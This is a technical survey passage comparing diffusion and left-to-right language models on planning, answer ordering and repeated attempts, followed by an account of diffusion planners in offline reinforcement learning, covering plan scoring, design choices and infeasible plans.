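In their star-graph study, Trainin and colleagues also compared full-scale models. They tested two diffusion models, DiffusionGemma and Dream, against the left-to-right models Gemma 4, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, again with worked examples and no extra training. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and Sudoku, and DiffusionGemma was the strongest model overall. On Trip Planning, Dream was competitive but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, largely because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its itineraries.

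These models differ in size, training data, later training and how they generate text. Even the closest pair, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, differ in training as well as generation method, because Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by training Gemma 4 further. Trainin and colleagues therefore don't claim that the choice between diffusion and left-to-right generation caused any differences in the results.

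DiffusionGemma's strength on Sudoku also seems limited to some versions of the puzzle. Google DeepMind found that it solved none of the puzzles in a different set. Training a small set of added weights on similar puzzles raised the share solved to 84.4 percent and cut the average number of denoising steps from about 41 to 11. The report gives no result for Gemma 4 after the same training, so the improvement is only weak evidence that diffusion helped.

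### Giving the answer before the reasoning

Sometimes a person or a program needs the answer at the top of the reply, with the reasoning below. A left-to-right model then has to write the answer before any of the reasoning. A diffusion model can leave space for the answer and fill it in after the reasoning.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured the effect of this on accuracy. They asked each model to give its reasoning before its answer, then its answer before its reasoning, and compared the results. They call a model *order-robust* if the change makes little difference to its accuracy. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5 lost about 67 percent of its accuracy, while LLaDA lost only about 4 percent. Yu and colleagues report that LLaDA's largest loss on any of their three tests was 14 percent, although one of their tables gives 17 percent.

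Dream is a diffusion model, but it lost about 46 percent on the same problems, so diffusion alone evidently doesn't make a model robust to changes in order. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited its dependence on order from the left-to-right model it started from.

In another test, the models had to find a few numbers hidden in a long passage and put them into a formula. Yu and colleagues also forced LLaDA to write from left to right.

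| Percent correct | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8 | 29.4 |
| LLaDA, most confident token first | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 |

Qwen was by far the most accurate when it could reason before answering. When the answer came first, LLaDA led by 28 points, and its lead was still 18 points when it had to write in the same order as Qwen. The freedom to write in any order therefore accounts for only about 10 points, and the rest must come from other differences between the models.

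The most-confident-first rule helps because the model usually has less confidence in a hard answer than in the steps leading to it. LLaDA filled in the answer by step 10 of 256 on average for the formula X + Y + Z, but not until step 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. It still got only one of the 109 hardest problems right, so answering later didn't make up for a lack of ability. The rule also worked poorly when the model's confidence in the answer was about the same as in the reasoning, as with X + Y − Z. LLaDA then often filled in an answer too soon and couldn't correct it.

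DiffusionGemma can correct itself within a block. Google DeepMind asked it to calculate $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$ and give the answer first. Its answer changed from −1 to −15 to the correct −25 as the working appeared below. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked out that the answer was −25 and had to add a correction. This is a single chosen example, but it illustrates how later text can change earlier text.

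### When the answer comes too early

The same freedom can do harm when the reasoning should come before the answer. A diffusion model may fill in the final answer before it has written the working above it, and the working then has to fit an answer that may be wrong.

*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared letting a model fill in tokens in any order with restricting it to tokens within 16 positions of the first hidden one. When instructed to think step by step, the model solved 74.3 percent of 1,069 GSM8K problems with free ordering and 83.2 percent with the restricted order. The instruction slightly lowered accuracy under free ordering and raised the share of replies that gave the answer before most of the reasoning from 15.9 to 24.5 percent.

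Those replies might belong to harder problems, so Yeom and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They reserved one position for a multiple-choice answer and kept it hidden until about halfway through generation. In the comparison runs, they instead delayed one reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared at about the same time as the answer. Dream's accuracy was 69.7 percent with the answer delayed and 55.8 percent with the reasoning token delayed. For LLaDA, the figures were 90.0 and 87.5 percent. Answering early therefore reduces accuracy, though reserving a position also led the models to answer much earlier than they normally would.

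In ordinary replies, the harm from leaving the order unrestricted depends on the model and the length allowed for the reply. On competition mathematics, restricting the order raised LLaDA's accuracy by 8.1 points when the reply had room for 512 tokens, but by only 0.4 points with 1,024. Dream rarely wrote its reasoning after the answer on these problems, as expected, since it generates text nearly left to right by default.

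Diffusion models usually reveal several tokens at once, which can itself cause errors. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) separated this effect from that of the order in which tokens are revealed. On GSM8K, filling in only the leftmost hidden tokens improved accuracy by 3 to 46 points, depending on the model, over choosing the tokens the model was most confident about from a wider window. Revealing one token at a time instead of several changed accuracy by at most two points. On these problems, a model can reveal several tokens at once with little loss of accuracy if they are the leftmost hidden ones.

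### Repeated attempts

Ni and colleagues compared the two orders over many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model has made $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ were correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@5 is about 78 percent.

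The measure gives higher scores to models whose attempts vary. A model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50 percent however many attempts it gets. A model that has a 30 percent chance on every problem scores 30 percent with one attempt but 97 percent with ten.

Ni and colleagues tested LLaDA, an improved version of it, and Dream on mathematics and code. With one attempt per problem, free ordering was competitive with left-to-right ordering and often better. The ordering was free only within blocks of 32 tokens, which may have prevented some of the early answers that Yeom and colleagues observed. With more attempts, left-to-right ordering did better. After 1,024 attempts per problem on a set of short programming tasks, LLaDA had solved 21.3 percent of the problems only with left-to-right ordering and 0.6 percent only with free ordering. Free ordering mostly found a subset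 of the same solutions. Larger blocks, which allow more freedom, also steadily lowered pass@k for 8, 32 and 128 attempts.

The proposed cause is that the model tends to fill in uncertain words only after the surrounding text has left few options. Many of these are connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Since". Ni and colleagues found that entropy at these words was much lower with free ordering than with left-to-right ordering, while the average over all tokens hardly changed. This fits their explanation, which is plausible but unconfirmed because they didn't change the order of these words alone.

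Pass@k matters for reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds it. Ni and colleagues therefore made LLaDA write from left to right while it trained on mathematics. After training, it reached 89.1 percent on GSM8K and could still reveal several tokens at once. These findings are consistent with the puzzle results, since Ni and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, and they acknowledge earlier findings that a free order helps with Sudoku.

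### Borrowing a plan

If diffusion models were good at planning a whole reply, a plan from another model should help them less than it helps a left-to-right model. To test the effect of such plans, St Sauver had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the correct answer. LLaDA and LLaMA then received the same plans in their prompts.

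| Percent correct, without and with a plan | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | LLaMA 3.1 8B (left-to-right) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 → 87.2 | 82.0 → 87.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 35.8 → 41.8 | 43.0 → 49.6 |
| Short programming tasks | 37.2 → 50.0 | 45.7 → 47.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1 → 31.2 | 19.1 → 31.2 |

The plans helped LLaDA much more than the other model on GSM8K and programming, but the two models gained about equally on competition mathematics and exactly equally on Countdown. St Sauver argues that a diffusion model struggles to coordinate distant parts of a reply when it writes them together, and that a plan guides all of them. LLaDA did follow the strategy in the plans. A plan with the wrong strategy reduced its accuracy on GSM8K by 16.3 points, while changing the numbers in the plan reduced it by only 1.1.

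LLaDA also had more room to improve on GSM8K. To check whether this explained the difference, St Sauver used a compressed version of LLaMA that scored 73.2 percent without a plan, slightly below LLaDA. With a plan, it gained 7.1 points, compared with LLaDA's 11.6, so the lower starting point explains only part of the difference.

The plans gave no real help with Sudoku and often made LLaDA worse, probably because a short paragraph can't easily describe how the digits in a grid constrain one another. LLaDA also gained nothing from its own plans. *Planned Diffusion* (Israel, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ways of writing in a single model, which first writes an outline from left to right, then fills in the outline's independent parts at the same time by diffusion. The main benefit is speed, with replies 1.27 to 1.81 times as fast as ordinary left-to-right writing and a small loss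 in quality.

### What written reasoning changes

A left-to-right model writes its tokens in order, but it can work through the problem before it starts the answer. In the star graph with the route 12, 40, 17, 22, it could first write "22 comes from 17, 17 comes from 40, and 40 comes from 12", then copy the route out forward. Each step takes one lookup, as it does for a diffusion model that fills in the route from the end. In Countdown, the model could write an equation, check whether the remaining numbers can still reach the target, and try another equation if they can't, all before giving its answer.

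Trainin and colleagues agree that written reasoning reduces the advantage of working backward by diffusion, but they point out that a model has to learn to use written reasoning. In their puzzle tests, Dream had room for only 32 tokens on Countdown and 24 on Sudoku, which is enough for an answer but not for much reasoning. Qwen2.5 had no special training in written reasoning. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 could use it, but a prompt full of short worked answers may still have led them to answer at once. The results are therefore good evidence that diffusion helps when a model has to answer directly, but much weaker evidence about models that reason at length first.

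DiffusionGemma allows a closer comparison because the same weights can also generate text from left to right. Google DeepMind tested both methods with and without the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before replying.

| Score, thinking off → on | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 50.8 → 69.1 | 57.5 → 84.2 | 80.0 → 88.3 |
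| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 → 73.2 | 67.2 → 79.8 | 73.7 → 82.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 60.6 → 69.1 | 58.3 → 71.4 | 72.6 → 77.1 |

On all three tests, thinking raised scores more when these weights generated text from left to right than when they used diffusion. On programming, diffusion scored 2.3 points higher than left-to-right generation without thinking, but 2.3 points lower with it. With thinking on, left-to-right generation scored higher on 19 of the report's 20 tests.

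The comparison is still unfair to diffusion in some ways. Google DeepMind trained the diffusion mode to finish in very few steps, and it wrote shorter replies, which left less room for reasoning. Most of the tests also measure general ability rather than planning. But if being able to write text in any order gave a large general advantage, it should have appeared somewhere in these results.

### The newest diffusion models

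*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes open models released in quick succession over the past year, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, which now has up to 35 billion parameters. The strongest diffusion model in Google DeepMind's comparison is Mercury 2, a commercial system from Inception Labs. It scored 91.7 on AIME, 75.2 on GPQA Diamond and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, about level with Gemma 4. But Gemma 4 is a fairly small open model, and Google DeepMind didn't include any of the leading autoregressive systems, the best of which are still well ahead of both.

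Google DeepMind attributes DiffusionGemma's shortfall partly to its short training and its focus on speed, so better-trained diffusion models may narrow the gap. For now, speed is the clearer reason to use one. On one graphics processor serving one user, DiffusionGemma writes about 1,480 tokens per second, compared with 303 for an accelerated version of Gemma 4. Gemma 4 catches up in total output when the processor handles about 32 requests at once.

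## How are plans scored, and which design choices matter?

A robot's planner has to favour plans that earn a lot of reward over plans that are merely plausible, and there are three main ways to do this. Guidance steers the denoising towards higher predicted reward, as in Diffuser. Best-of-N selection generates N plans without changing the denoising, then executes the one that a critic scores highest. Trajectory-weighted training gives high-scoring recordings more weight, so the model learns to generate more plans like them.

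Lu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of these and other design choices, training and testing more than 6,000 diffusion models, mostly on D4RL. Best-of-N selection usually beat guidance, even though the planner generated its candidates without using reward.

### Choosing the best of many plans

*FlowRL* (2026) describes best-of-N as the simplest way to improve a diffusion policy after training, and traces its offline use to a 2023 system that chose among single actions. Lu and colleagues use it to choose among whole plans. They train three networks on the same recordings: a planner that generates future states, an inverse dynamics model that supplies actions, and a critic $V$. The critic sees the states from a stretch of a recording and learns to predict the discounted reward from the start of that stretch onward:

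$$R_t = \sum_{h=0}^{\text{end}} \gamma^h r_{t+h}.$$

The sum runs to the end of the recording, so a plan's score also includes what usually happened after similar stretches. In the mazes, each step subtracts 1 point, so shorter routes score higher.

To act, the planner does the following:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Generate $N$ plans from separate random noise, each starting at $s$.
3. Score every finished plan with the critic and keep the best.
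4. Give $s$ and the next state in that plan to the inverse dynamics model, execute the action it returns, and start again.

The critic scores only finished plans, so it avoids the errors that guidance makes in scoring noisy ones.

The number of plans needed depends on how rare good ones are. If a fraction $q$ of the generated plans are good, the chance that at least one of $N$ plans is good is $1-(1-q)^N$. With $N = 50$, the study's default, the chance is 99.5 percent when one plan in ten is good, about 39 percent when one in a hundred is, and 5 percent when one in a thousand is.

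Selection also stays closer to the data than strong guidance does. In the earlier example, where recorded speeds followed $N(0,1)$, strong guidance toward higher speeds moved the typical plan's speed to 5. If we instead draw 50 plans with speeds from $N(0,1)$ and select the fastest, its speed is about 2.25 on average.

Generating more plans can eventually make the chosen plan worse. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of plans, $N$, in the largest D4RL maze. With one plan, the planner often missed the good routes, but with 500 or 5,000 it tended to pick implausible routes that the critic had overrated. A search through a learned dynamics model fails in much the same way.

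Ki and colleagues instead learn which starting noise leads to good plans. Their denoising adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same plan. For each state, a small network outputs a normal distribution over starting noise. Training rewards the network for high-value plans and penalises it for moving far from the standard noise distribution. The planner then needs to generate only one plan. On four D4RL tasks, this matched or beat best-of-N selection.

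### What the 6,000 models showed

Lu and colleagues searched for the best combination of settings, then changed one component at a time. They call the resulting planner Diffusion Veteran. The table compares ways of favouring good plans, with the settings used for Diffusion Veteran's reported scores.

| Average score | AntMaze | Maze2D | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | 83.2 | 163.6 | 83.8 |
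| Classifier guidance | 71.3 | 107.4 | 59.9 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 50.6 | 93.5 | 83.8 |
| No scoring | 68.3 | 37.2 | 52.0 |

In Kitchen, classifier-free guidance scored even higher, at 88.6, when the planned states were spaced differently. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the data contains many near-optimal examples. The two maze datasets contain many, but most Kitchen recordings are far from optimal. This fits the arithmetic above, since choosing among 50 plans helps little if the model almost never generates a good one. Classifier-free guidance can condition plans on a high return even when such examples are rare. It may do worse in the mazes because it conditions on the same return throughout, although the reward still available changes as the task proceeds.

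In the AntMaze column, a planner with no scoring reached 68.3, compared with 13.3 for Diffuser, so most of the improvement over Diffuser there came from design choices other than scoring.

One of these choices is the *stride*, the number of time steps between successive states in the plan. A plan with 32 states reaches 31 steps ahead at a stride of 1 and 465 steps ahead at a stride of 15. At a stride of 15, the inverse dynamics model has to infer the next action from two states that are 15 steps apart, but longer strides usually improved the score. In Maze2D, it rose from 142.4 at a stride of 1 to 163.6 at a stride of 15, and in Kitchen it rose from 77.5 at a stride of 1 to 83.8 at a stride of 4.

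The stride had a less regular effect in AntMaze, where the score was 57.8 at a stride of 1, 29.6 at 5, 79.4 at 15 and 83.2 at 25. A version with a U-Net improved steadily as the stride rose from 1 to 15, so the drop at 5 probably came from how the stride interacted with other settings. The stride also affected how classifier guidance compared with best-of-N selection. At a stride of 1, guidance scored 66.6 in AntMaze, ahead of best-of-N selection.

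Generating only states and inferring the actions with inverse dynamics helped most with complicated bodies. At a stride of 1, this scored 57.8 in AntMaze, compared with 44.2 for generating states and actions together. In Kitchen, the scores were 77.5 and 52.3. In Maze2D, where an action is a two-dimensional push, generating both together did slightly better, scoring 151.1 compared with 142.4.

A transformer with one layer was too small for everything except the simplest maze, but adding more layers did not always raise scores.

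Lu and colleagues repeated these comparisons on eight tasks with a simulated robotic hand, where most of the gains were smaller. Best-of-N selection averaged 69.5, classifier-free guidance 67.7 and classifier guidance 62.0. Inverse dynamics added 1.6 points, and a longer stride added 0.7. Network depth mattered far more, with scores of 23.3 for one layer, 69.5 for two and 68.1 for three. Decision Diffuser, tuned separately for each task, scored 71.2, slightly above Diffusion Veteran.

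### Do the planners use distant steps?

Diffusion Veteran replaces Diffuser's U-Net, which uses local filters, with a transformer. This lets every position in the plan attend directly to every other. The transformer did better than the U-Net on eight of the nine maze and Kitchen tasks.

The transformer's advantage varied greatly. In AntMaze at a stride of 15, the U-Net scored 81.1, slightly above the transformer's 79.4. In Kitchen at a stride of 4, the U-Net scored 24.6 and the transformer 83.8. The Kitchen result probably exaggerates the benefit of long-range connections, because Diffuser and Decision Diffuser also used U-Nets and scored 54.1 and 65.8 there. On the robotic-hand tasks, U-Nets with 4 and 16 million parameters failed completely, while one with 63 million scored 67.8, nearly as high as a transformer with 2.6 million.

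Lu and colleagues also examined the transformer's attention weights, which measure how much each position draws on each of the others. In Kitchen, the first layer gave more weight to distant positions than to nearby ones. The typical distance was about 25 positions at a stride of 1 and about 6 positions, or 24 time steps, at a stride of 4. These distances span nearly the same amount of time, which suggests that the interval reflects something about the task.

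The attention maps are good evidence that the planner uses long-range context, but much weaker evidence that it benefits from bidirectional context. Many of the maps contain diagonal lines, which show positions attending to a point a fixed number of steps earlier. An autoregressive model could do the same. The maps also contain vertical lines, where many positions attend to the same key step. Positions before that step are using future context, which an autoregressive model can't do, but attention weights don't measure how much this affects the chosen action. The study did not include a direct test, which would train the same transformer with later positions hidden and compare the scores.

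### Planners against policies

The next table compares Diffusion Veteran with earlier planners and two diffusion policies, Diffusion-QL and IDQL. Diffusion-QL trains its policy to choose actions that a critic rates highly, while IDQL samples many actions and uses a critic to select one.

| Average D4RL score | AntMaze | Kitchen | Maze2D | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (planner) | 13.3 | 54.1 | 119.5 | 77.5 |
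| Decision Diffuser (planner) | 3.0 | 65.8 | not reported | 81.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran (planner) | 83.2 | 83.8 | 163.6 | 83.5 |
| Diffusion-QL (policy) | 80.5 | 60.3 | 159.8 | 89.1 |
| IDQL (policy) | 75.2 | 66.6 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that planning helps when a task has precise goals and the reward comes late. In the locomotion tasks, the agent gets a reward at every step for moving forward, so it can do well by choosing each action for its effect on speed and balance, without planning a route.

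The maze results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. An and Zhou reran the planner Diffusion Veteran and the policy Diffusion-QL with matching noise schedules for choosing actions. The planner scored 81.2 in AntMaze and 159.5 in Maze2D, while the policy scored 81.4 and 158.2. The only clear difference was on locomotion, where the planner scored 83.4 and the policy 88.8.

A policy can choose a good first move in a maze without generating the route because its critic's values already account for future rewards. The critic learns to value each state at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Repeated updates carry the goal's value back through the maze, one step at a time, until it reaches the start.

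Kitchen remains the best evidence for planning, but the planner's lead over IDQL was largest on the "partial" dataset, which includes some recordings of the whole task (94.0 against 66.7). On the "mixed" dataset, which has no complete recordings, it led by only 73.6 to 66.5. The planner may have gained more from imitating complete examples than from combining pieces of different ones.

The kind of critic may also help explain the locomotion results. Diffusion Veteran's critic ranks plans by the returns that similar recordings earned, while a policy's critic can estimate the value of behaviour that is better than what was recorded. But An and Zhou found that choosing better actions closed little of the gap. Their combination of planner and policy raised the planner's locomotion average by only about one point, to 84.5. The combination's best averages were 85.7 in AntMaze and 168.9 in Maze2D.

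They also tried a simpler method, sampling several actions from the inverse dynamics model and using a critic to pick one. This improved locomotion but helped only modestly in Maze2D. The critic can only choose among the actions the model proposes, and An and Zhou warn that with more candidates, it is more likely to pick one whose value it overestimates.

### How far D4RL can settle the question

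Small differences between D4RL scores should carry little weight. Most of the earlier scores in the table come from other papers, with different code and amounts of tuning, and the copying isn't always reliable. For example, the table lists Decision Diffuser at 65.8 in Kitchen, but Ajay and colleagues reported 61. Qiu and Lin (2025) reran Diffusion Veteran in Kitchen for *Fast and Stable Diffusion Planning through Variational Adaptive Weighting* and got 76.1 instead of 83.8. That is still above both policies, but the drop is larger than many reported gains. The original error margins don't reflect this kind of variation because they cover different test episodes, not repeated training.

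The tuning also makes the results less strictly offline. Lu and colleagues measured performance by running planners in the simulator, and they reported results for Diffusion Veteran with a different stride for each group of tasks. Someone with only a fixed set of recordings and no safe way to test a robot couldn't choose a stride this way.

A further limitation of changing one component at a time is that the other settings were already tuned to work with the original choice. The effect of stride on the guidance results shows how much this can matter. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test planning from camera images or with part of the state hidden, and that total reward does not measure safety or reliability.

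### Giving better recordings more weight

Trajectory-weighted training multiplies the usual denoising loss for each recording by a weight $w(\tau)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(\tau)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^k, k)\rVert^2\right].$$

Weighting the recordings during training has the same effect as training on a dataset in which each recording appears in proportion to its weight. An ideal model would then generate plans with probability proportional to $p(\tau)\,w(\tau)$. Guidance is meant to produce the same kind of distribution but has to approximate it during sampling. Weighting avoids that approximation but fixes the preference during training, so a new reward requires a new model.

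In *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2026) set the weight to a recording's total reward divided by the maximum possible. Their full system averaged 87.9 on locomotion, compared with 77.5 for Diffuser. Removing the weighting lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.8 points on the six datasets they tested, about as much as scores vary between training runs. Removing a separate term that encouraged realistic transitions lowered them by 1.5 to 3.7 points.

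Weighting recordings in proportion to their scores favours the best ones only mildly. A recording that earned 90 percent of the maximum counts 1.5 times as much as one that earned 60 percent. With an exponential weight, $\exp(\text{score}/0.1)$, it would count about 20 times as much. Steeper weights favour the best recordings more strongly but leave the model with fewer examples to learn from.

Another option is to weight a recording by its *advantage*, the amount by which its return exceeds what a learned baseline predicted. This avoids favouring a recording just because it started in an easy position. *GRID-Planner* (2026) uses such weights. Lu and colleagues used them only for locomotion, where Diffusion Veteran scored lower even with the weighting.

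Qiu and Lin's weights adjust how much each noise level contributes to training, and they treat good and bad recordings alike. Combined with a related method called flow matching, they let a planner exceed Diffusion Veteran's Maze2D scores after a few thousand training steps. The original method needed at least 50,000 to reach those scores.

### Learning from its own scored plans

An agent that can keep collecting experience can also train on the plans it scores. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) presents GTP, in which a diffusion model proposes action sequences and learned dynamics models predict where each would lead. For a horizon $H$, the score is

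$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat r_h + \gamma^H V(\hat s_H),$$

the predicted rewards along the way plus the critic's estimate of everything after the last predicted state $\hat s_H$. The diffusion model then trains on the best sequences, with weights proportional to $\exp(J/\lambda)$, and proposes better ones next time.

If the scores stayed fixed and training were perfect, $n$ rounds would turn the original distribution $p_0$ into one proportional to $p_0 \exp(nJ/\lambda)$. When two plans differ in score by $\lambda$, each round multiplies the odds of the better one by $e$, or about 2.7. More rounds can therefore turn a mild preference into a strong one, but they can't create a plan that $p_0$ would never generate.

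The model can also narrow to a small range of plans, because the best of its own plans differ little from those it already generates. GTP adds candidates by adjusting good plans in the direction that raises their predicted score. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body, the full system had an average return of 5,546, which fell to 1,652 without these candidates. Using one dynamics model instead of several reduced the full system's return to 1,998.

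GTP also revises plans as it searches. It keeps the best few candidates, fixes one more action in each, adds some noise to the remaining actions and denoises them again. Replacing this search with best-of-N selection reduced the return on Walker2d to 3,177. The drop was much larger than the variation between runs, so selection alone can give a much lower return when the model's first proposals are poor.

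The critic can cause trouble too, if it has learned the value of someone else's behaviour. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split its error into two parts:

$$V - V^{\text{planner}} = \underbrace{(V - V^{\text{policy}})}_{\text{poor estimate}} + \underbrace{(V^{\text{policy}} - V^{\text{planner}})}_{\text{wrong behaviour}}.$$

Here $V^{\text{policy}}$ is the value of following the policy used to train the critic, and $V^{\text{planner}}$ is the value of continuing to plan. Better training can shrink only the first part. On a simulated humanoid running task, the critics of two earlier methods had average errors between 29 and 82 percent. Ye and Elsheikh train a diffusion policy to imitate the planner's recent choices, with more weight on high-advantage actions, so that the critic learns from behaviour close to the planner's. This gave more accurate value estimates and better average performance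 across 14 tasks.

The same mismatch can affect Diffusion Veteran. If the ball in the recordings often comes near the goal and then wanders off, the critic may give a low score to a plan that ends near the goal, even though the planner's next few moves would take the ball straight there.

Planning can also help on locomotion when learning is online. Given the same amount of experience, GTP with a four-step horizon beat two diffusion policies on all five locomotion tasks. It also beat its own one-step version on all five, raising the return on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 10,372 to 13,944. The planners' weaker locomotion results on D4RL may therefore be partly due to learning from fixed recordings, although GTP also differs from those planners because it simulates the effects of its actions. Horizons longer than four steps worsened performance on HalfCheetah, which the paper attributes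 to errors in the learned dynamics. On a task where a robot arm slides an object to a target, performance levelled off instead.

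## Why do diffusion planners produce plans that cannot be carried out?

A plan can look realistic and earn a high score, yet be impossible to carry out. An obvious example is a route that runs through a wall. It is harder to notice when no action connects two neighbouring states. Suppose a push can change the ball's speed by at most 0.1 per step, but the plan has the ball at rest in one column and moving at 0.5 in the next. Both states are possible, but the ball can't get from one to the other in a single step. A plan is *feasible* if the real system could make every transition in it.

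Infeasible plans are common. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows a maze trip for which 5 of Diffuser's 64 plans crossed a wall. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) tests Diffuser on random pairs of start and goal in D4RL's largest maze. At least one plan crossed a wall for 50 percent of the pairs when Diffuser made ten plans per pair, 62 percent when it made 20, and 66 percent when it made 30. If every plan had the same independent chance of failing, the last two figures would be 75 and 88 percent. The slower rise suggests that failures are concentrated in certain difficult trips.

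### What the training loss leaves out

The standard training loss has no term for walls or dynamics. It measures squared error in the predicted noise, which at any given noise level is proportional to squared error in the plan. Suppose one network misplaces each of 100 positions by 0.1 in an open corridor, for a total squared error of $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. Another network gets 99 positions exactly right but puts one a full unit away, inside a wall. Its total squared error is also 1, even though only its plan is impossible to carry out.

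A model that matched its training data perfectly would produce only feasible plans, because every recording shows something the system really did, but it could only replay those recordings. A useful planner has to generalise, for instance by joining the start of one recording to the end of another. However, it can also join two recordings that pass on opposite sides of a thin wall, producing a plan that goes through the wall.

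### Where the errors come from

Some infeasible plans come from sampling alone. When the recorded routes split around a pillar, an imperfect network with a limited number of denoising steps may produce a plan between them, through the pillar. Feng and colleagues' five bad plans are good evidence that sampling can go wrong even when nothing steers plans towards high reward, because Diffuser had only a start and a goal to satisfy. But the team didn't test whether the bad plans lay between two good routes. Overwriting the start and goal at each step is an approximation, so it may also have contributed.

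Guidance adds a different error, because the usual reward predictor learns the wrong quantity for noisy plans. Its gradient therefore differs from the one that exact guidance needs, and Lee and Choi call this difference the guidance gap. They argue that at a given noise level, the gap for some noisy plans grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the plan, so a plan four times as long could have twice the error. Their proof treats the clean plan as equally uncertain in every direction around the noisy one. This ignores the structure that the diffusion model has learned, so the result is more a reason to worry about long plans than an estimate of the actual error.

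A wrong push is especially harmful to a half-finished plan. Random noise with many entries has an almost fixed length. For 600 standard normal numbers, the length nearly always falls between 22 and 27. At each noise level, the network has therefore trained only on arrays at roughly one distance from a recorded plan. A wrong push can move the array to a different distance, where the network's output is unreliable, and the next denoising step starts from that output. The early steps also settle the broad route, such as which side of the pillar to take, and later steps mostly refine it.

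Lee and Choi call inaccurate guidance the main cause of infeasible plans. Their wall-crossing counts don't support this, because they come from a test without reward guidance. In a more relevant experiment, they steered Diffuser towards rare kinds of route. It found new ways through the maze but also tended to produce more plans that crossed walls. They show this in pictures and don't count the failures. Even exact guidance can push plans beyond anything in the data if the reward is strong enough.

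Best-of-N selection avoids guidance, but it can go wrong at the last stage, when the critic picks a plan. The critic learns from recorded stretches of states, none of which contain an impossible jump. If a plan jumps through a wall to a spot near the goal, the critic may well score it as an unusually fast route. One such plan is enough to spoil the selection, and if one plan in a hundred has this flaw, more than 99 percent of 500-plan batches will contain at least one. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, drew 500 plans at a time in a maze and found that the critic could select plans that crossed walls or left the maze.

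Neither replanning nor the inverse dynamics model helps when the plan's first step is impossible. The model still returns an action when no action connects the two states, and nothing in its training determines what that action should be.

### Damaging a plan to see whether it comes back

One way to detect a bad plan is to add noise to it, let the diffusion model remove the noise, and measure how much the plan has changed. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, call the average change the *restoration gap*:

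$$\text{gap}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\lVert\, \tau - \text{denoise}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\, \big\rVert.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Denoising should leave a plan that follows a corridor nearly unchanged, but it should turn a plan that cuts through a wall into a different one, because the model has learned to produce routes that go around walls.

Lee and colleagues found that Diffuser's plans for the large maze had larger gaps when they crossed walls than when they didn't. Plans with larger gaps also performed worse, and the gap predicted performance better than two quality measures from image generation. They checked detection directly only in the maze, where impossible plans are easy to identify. They also proved that a suitable threshold keeps both false alarms and missed detections rare, but the proof assumes that the network's output is much larger for bad plans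 than for good ones, which is most of what needs to be shown.

The gap measures how familiar a plan is, which isn't quite the same as whether it is feasible. If a route is possible but rare in the recordings, the model may reconstruct it as a more common route, which produces a large gap.

To improve plans as well as judge them, Lee and colleagues train a network to predict the gap from a noisy plan, then steer the denoising towards a smaller predicted gap. The sampler can exploit this new predictor too, and performance fell as they increased the planning budget. They therefore measure how much each part of the plan contributes to the predicted gap and penalise plans where this contribution changes sharply between neighbouring parts. On two block-stacking tasks, the average score rose from 48.8 to 58.2 when they steered with the predicted gap alone, and to 61.0 when they added the penalty.

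### Outvoting the bad plans

If most plans are good, an agent can follow the majority without working out which ones are bad. Feng and colleagues do this with a *Trajectory Aggregation Tree*, which merges many plans into one branching structure:

1. The current state forms the root of the tree.
2. Each new plan follows an existing branch for as long as its states closely match the states there, then starts a branch of its own.
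3. Each state in a plan adds weight to its place in the tree. A state $t$ steps into the plan adds $0.98^t$, so more distant predictions count for less.
4. The agent heads for the next state with the most weight, deletes the branches it didn't take, and keeps the rest for the next decision.

Old plans keep some influence after the agent has moved on. The tree averages states only when they are nearly alike, so it doesn't blend a left turn with a right turn.

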